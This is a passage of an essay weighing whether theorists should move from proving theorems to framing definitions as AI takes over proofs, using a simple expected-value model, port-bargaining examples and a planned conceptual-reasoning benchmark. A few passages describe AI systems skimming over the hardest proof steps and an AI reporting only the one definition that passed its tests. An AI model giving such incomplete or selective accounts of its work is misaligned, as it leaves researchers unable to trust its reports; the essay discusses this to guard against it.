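Finally, framing has to be valuable, and people have to be able to make progress on it. Mathematicians strongly support the claim that it is valuable. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven researchers write that most of the important parts of modern research consist of working out what the question is and building a framework to answer it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was possible only after William Thurston found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton invented a new process that changes their shape. The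 example is weaker evidence of how much an ordinary researcher would achieve by switching to framing, since ideas as good as Thurston's are rare.

### A simple model

Suppose a task is worth v if somebody completes it. Let c be the chance that AI will complete it in time, r the chance that people will recognize good AI output when they see it, and t the amount that an hour of human work achieves. The expected gain from an hour of human work now is

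v(1 − c·r)·t.

With probability c·r, people will get a usable result from AI anyway, and the hour will have added nothing. Otherwise it adds v·t.

The values below are only illustrative. All tasks have the same v, and v and t are 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Task | c | r | t | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof** | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.109 |
| **Framing** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| **Framing, with slow human progress** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.065 |
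| **Framing, with better recognition** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 |
| **Framing, with both changes** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.037 |

In the first two rows, an hour of framing is worth about six times as much as an hour of proving. The advantage disappears if an hour of framing achieves less than about a sixth as much as an hour of proving. That could easily happen, because people can spend months on a definition and get nowhere.

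Better recognition shrinks the gap but can't reverse it alone. Even if people always recognized a good framing, the gain would be 0.3, because there would still be a 30% chance that AI wouldn't produce one in time. But better recognition makes the case for moving more sensitive to how much an hour of framing achieves. With r at 0.9, working on proofs is better if an hour of framing achieves less than about 29% as much as an hour of proving.

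The case for moving also depends on which proofs people would give up. If AI has a 6% chance of proving a theorem, as with famous open problems, the gain from human work rises to 0.94 for the same t. In practice t would be tiny for such a theorem, since experts have usually tried to prove it already.

The model assumes that only AI output is hard to recognize as good, which overstates the gain from framing. People who can't tell whether an AI's definition is good will have the same trouble with a colleague's. If human work also counts only when people recognize it as good, the gain from framing falls to 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, while the gain from proofs barely changes, at 0.108. The gain from framing is then three times the gain from proofs, instead of six times.

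Another omission biases the model towards proofs. The model assumes that the worst an AI can do is fail to help, but people may accept a bad framing from an AI and build on it for years. Researchers who spend time on framing could prevent some of that harm. The model also leaves out the hours people spend judging AI output, and it assumes that every hour is equally productive. The first day spent on a neglected definition probably achieves more than the hundredth, and a gifted prover may be mediocre at framing. So even if the field should spend more time on framing, some researchers should keep proving theorems.

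### What mathematicians recommend

Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, come closest to recommending that researchers move from proofs to framing. They study machine learning theory, and in the summer of 2025 they used AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of several months. They described a network of learning programs that each receive different features of the same data. They told the AI that, in a long enough chain, some program should quickly reach the best possible linear model, and suggested why. The AI turned this into precise definitions, theorems and proofs, which they corrected.

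They conclude that AI still can't identify which results are interesting or useful, and they hope for a research culture that values taste, the choice of problems and modelling above technical skill for its own sake. Their experience supports moving human researchers from proofs to framing, but the AI also wrote the first version of the definitions, so it helped with framing even in a project whose ideas came from people.

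Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) only partly supports a move from proofs to framing. Tao argues that mathematicians should put less emphasis on generating proofs, and especially on being the first to solve a problem. He wants them to work instead on digesting proofs, which includes explaining them, refereeing them and reworking the best of them into the form that textbooks will teach. He considers theory building at least as significant as problem solving but says that it needs a separate analysis, so the essay doesn't recommend moving people into it.

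Digestion overlaps with framing because it includes working out what a theorem means and stating it in its natural generality. Tao suggests that people publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. That standard seems too strict for a routine fact about two particular programs, but it makes more sense for a theorem meant to guide AI developers. Someone who could explain why DupocBot defects against CupodBot would know that the proof needs both programs to have the same budget, and would warn a developer whose systems have different budgets.

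### Dividing the work by urgency

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to divide research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) mainly by when the answers are needed. DiGiovanni wants people to work now on conceptual questions that may become urgent before AI can answer them, such as when an agent acting alone would want to use an SPI and how early decisions about AI could rule out using one.

For example, two AIs might each be able to lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both could lock in the demand before discovering that the demands are incompatible. Advice on avoiding such commitments is useless once the AIs have made them. In the model, these questions have a low c, because a good answer from AI would probably come too late.

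Other conceptual questions can wait for AI assistants because they seem less urgent or less tractable, though still important. One example is how an AI's views on decision theory affect its incentives to use SPIs. AI has more time to answer a less urgent question, so c is higher. People achieve less per hour on a less tractable question, so t is lower. Either change makes human work on the question now less valuable.

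The Center intends to hand over framing to AI as well as proofs, rather than leave framing to humans, as its planned benchmark shows. Besides formalizing and proving results, the tasks include telling important objections from superficially plausible ones, reproducing unpublished results, finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims, and judging the work of other AIs or people. The scores are supposed to show which tasks AI can do from start to finish, and where it should stop and check with a person.

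People would also prepare material for the handover. DiGiovanni suggests collecting annotated examples, including useful exchanges with AI and arguments that look compelling but have subtle flaws. Researchers would write down well-defined open questions and their criteria for good work, separating those that AI can check easily from those that need human judgment. For now, the Center plans to keep the benchmark private rather than offer it to AI companies for training, since better conceptual reasoning could also have harmful uses.

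By the summer of 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was building the benchmark and had invited outside researchers to work on automating conceptual research. It's too early to say whether the handover will work. Dividing questions by urgency requires a judgment that no proof can check, and answering one question can change the urgency of another. Suppose it turns out that an agent's demands must be the same as if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse the SPI. DiGiovanni thinks this would make it more likely that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Deciding when to adopt them would then become much more urgent.

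Even so, urgency is a better basis for dividing the work than whether a task is framing or proof. On that basis, researchers have reason to leave framing that isn't urgent, and to prove a theorem themselves if they need it soon and AI keeps failing to prove it.

### Failed proofs as tests of definitions

People who hand over all their proofs may lose one of their best ways to improve a framing. The classic source for this objection is Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a philosophical dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2. The dialogue begins with a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

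1. Remove one face of the polyhedron and stretch the rest out flat. The formula holds for the polyhedron if V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Remove triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. V − E + F again stays the same.
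4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The proof shows why the formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame. With one face removed, the frame's surface still has a hole through it, so it cannot be stretched flat. A cube with a hollow inside fails at the same step, because its surface comes in two separate pieces. The failure points to a better definition that admits only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Someone who knew only that the formula was false for picture frames could exclude picture frames, but would not know what else to exclude.

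The same can happen in bargaining theory. In the earlier port example, an AI assistant called a procedure "harmless" if neither shipping company could end up with fewer berths than when talks fail. Company B wants to know whether it will get at least the four berths a year it averages now. Suppose a researcher tries to prove that it will. The definition guarantees B only as many berths as it gets when talks fail, so the proof requires that number to be at least four. The number is zero, so the proof fails. The researcher has found the bad assumption and a way to repair it, which is to promise each company at least four berths if talks fail.

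The assistant's own proof met no such obstacle, because a proof attempt tests a definition only if it is aimed at the claim the prover cares about.

This objection is a good reason to study failed proofs, but people can do that without writing all the proofs themselves. They can ask an AI to prove both the informal claim and the formal one, and to report where it got stuck. Anybody can check a counterexample, such as the division that leaves B with one berth, but people learn much less if the AI reports only that it found no proof.

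Much of this information is currently lost. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. Referees for Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly found that AI systems wrote out the routine steps in detail and hurried over the hardest ones. An AI using a proof assistant would have to complete those hard steps, but it would not have to explain which assumption made them possible.

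Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, describe a workflow that preserves more of the research record. Their agents can run for many hours and add every experiment and derivation to a single report, which a researcher reads from time to time before changing the plan. They observe that research rarely has a fixed goal at the start, and that researchers have to decide when to reformulate a conjecture. A log of failed attempts would help with that decision if somebody reads it and the AI wrote it honestly.

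The first few proofs about a new definition are therefore worth a researcher's close attention, and perhaps worth doing by hand. For example, when Duclaux and colleagues wanted to prove that DupocBot and CupodBot behave symmetrically, they had to redesign how programs are named. By the fortieth pairing of programs, the definitions have probably stopped changing and a researcher has little left to learn from writing the proof.

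### Keeping the ability to judge

Researchers may also need practice at proofs to be good at framing. Kearns and Roth explain that doctoral students learn which approaches are promising and which questions are worth asking by spending years working through technical arguments. A student who gets every proof from an AI may never acquire the judgment needed to use the AI well. As a young mathematician, Tao found Jean Bourgain's papers very frustrating, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by working through them.

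These experienced researchers are describing how they and their students learned. They haven't measured whether people who stop proving theorems become worse at choosing definitions. The worry is still reasonable, because the skills overlap. For example, a person has to know how to look for a missing assumption to notice that the argument about the port needs d to be at least 4.

Kearns and Roth suggest that junior researchers write some papers without AI and perhaps learn to use AI in a separate part of their training. They compare this with programming after the early 1960s, when most programmers stopped writing machine code but the best still understood how a compiler produced it. Tao also wants tight limits on AI in the education of young mathematicians.

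Practicing proofs takes time away from framing, but it can increase the amount of effective framing work a researcher does. Suppose a researcher who spends all five working days on framing slowly loses skill and ends up 70% as effective. They then do the equivalent of 3.5 fully effective days of framing a week. A researcher who spends one day on proofs and stays fully effective does 4. These figures are invented, but if one day of proofs a week preserves full effectiveness, it is worthwhile whenever effectiveness would otherwise fall below 80%.

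Moving to framing is less worthwhile if AI will soon do most of that too, because researchers would have fewer years to use the skill. But people would still need some of it to judge the AI's framings. The loss also matters less for established researchers, who have already had years of practice, than for students. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, reports that some mathematicians now see AI as a threat to the value of graduate study. If fewer people train as theorists, fewer will be able to judge a framing in ten years, whatever today's researchers decide.

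### When AI can frame too

A researcher who moves to framing to stay ahead of AI may not stay ahead for long. *Math after AI* (2026), an essay on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently unable to pose problems or build theories will be disappointed. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that algorithms sometimes came up with a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with very little human help. Kearns and Roth say that AI contributed crucial ideas to their more recent papers. Models' scores on tests of conceptual reasoning are also rising steadily.

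A conjecture is only one part of a framing, and an AI can propose a conjecture about existing definitions without assessing whether those definitions are good. But it would be rash to plan on AI remaining weak at the other parts of framing.

In the model, better AI raises c, but that alone doesn't remove the case for human work on framing. If AI were certain to produce a good framing in time but people had only an even chance of recognizing it, the gain from human work would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, still well above the 0.109 for proofs. If people could recognize good framings 90% of the time, the gain would fall to 0.1, slightly below the gain for proofs. So once AI is good at framing, the main reason for people to work on it is that they can't reliably tell when the AI has done it well.

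A Windows on Theory essay makes a similar argument for keeping human scientists. The benefits of basic research are so unpredictable and slow to appear that people couldn't soon verify whether AI was choosing questions as well as human scientists do. For example, the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which later became important in cryptography. But the essay predicts that people will be able to understand AI's answers, because AI will find abstractions that make its results readable. If that happens, r will rise along with c.

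Progress in AI should affect which framings people work on. A theory that would take five years to develop is a poor choice if AI may be able to develop it in two. It would be much better to work on a definition that a developer needs this year, or on a question so vague that nobody could yet explain to an AI what a good answer would look like.

### Trying many framings

When AI can produce proofs quickly, researchers can choose a framing by trial and error. A researcher who needed a month for each proof had to think hard about a definition before trying to prove anything with it. With AI, the same researcher could try fifty definitions and see which ones lead to the expected theorems. On this view, people should spend less time deliberating about framings and use proofs to choose between them.

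Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to testing many definitions. In First Proof's October test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for a total of $36, and the system that solved nine cost $1,888. At those prices, testing fifty definitions against four theorems each, or 200 problems, would cost about $720 with the first system and about $38,000 with the second, before paying for any translation into Lean. Klowden and Tao expect it to become much easier to see how an argument changes when its foundations change. Logicians have traditionally done this only many years after the original proof.

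For the ten berths in the port, one could compare three definitions of "harmless":

| Each company must get at least | Berths guaranteed to each | Most unequal division allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **what it gets when talks fail** | 0 | 10 and 0 |
| **what it usually averages** | 4 | 6 and 4 |
| **an equal share** | 5 | 5 and 5 |

An AI could produce this table in seconds, and the table is enough to reject the definition in the top row. It doesn't show which of the other two definitions is better. To choose between them, somebody has to decide whether "harmless" should mean that nobody loses compared with the past or that neither party gets less than the other.

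Trying many definitions also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass every test. Suppose an AI tries fifty bad definitions, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the AI reports only a definition that passed, that definition will seem to have been rigorously tested. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the tests in advance and asking the AI to report every definition it tried.

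Because AI makes proofs easier to produce, theorists have good reason to change how they work on framing. They should probably spend less time perfecting one definition and more time comparing several. But they will then have more definitions to judge, and their ability to judge them hasn't improved.

### Working on the means of judgment

People could also work on raising r by finding better ways to tell good framings from bad ones. In the model, AI provides a usable framing with probability c·r. If c is 0.7, raising r by one percentage point adds 0.007 to the expected value of each task. Over 100 tasks that adds 0.7, slightly more than the 0.65 from one unit of human framing work. With only ten tasks, r has to rise by more than nine points to match that 0.65.

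This kind of work is therefore most valuable if there will be many framings to judge and the same methods apply to all of them. Cooperative-AI theory alone may be too small a field to justify the work, but better ways of judging conceptual arguments would also help other AI safety research.

Cooper and colleagues give a related reason for building their Conceptual Reasoning Index. Once AI can reduce risks from AI as well as human experts can, its output may far exceed what people produce unaided. They think much may then depend on how early AI reaches that point relative to when it gains dangerous abilities. One way to reach that point sooner is to improve the skills that safety research needs, including reasoning about how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. Developers can't improve those skills deliberately without a way to measure them.

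The argument is plausible but unfinished, and Cooper has promised further posts that make the case properly. It also combines two aims that are separate in the model. Training an AI to reason better raises c, and giving people a reliable test of its reasoning raises r. If the AI improves but the tests don't, people will receive more good framings without being able to identify them.

Oesterheld has made this move. According to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he used to be assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. He now works at Redwood Research on improving models' conceptual reasoning. One person's career choice is weak evidence about what everyone else should do, but it does show that experience in cooperative-AI theory is useful for this work, since he wrote most of the decision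 theory questions in the index.

It would be a mistake for all the theorists to follow him. To test whether an AI can judge a definition, people need examples that someone has already sorted into good and bad. DiGiovanni's benchmark, for instance, needs unpublished results about SPIs for AI to reproduce. These results will run out unless some people keep working on the theory.
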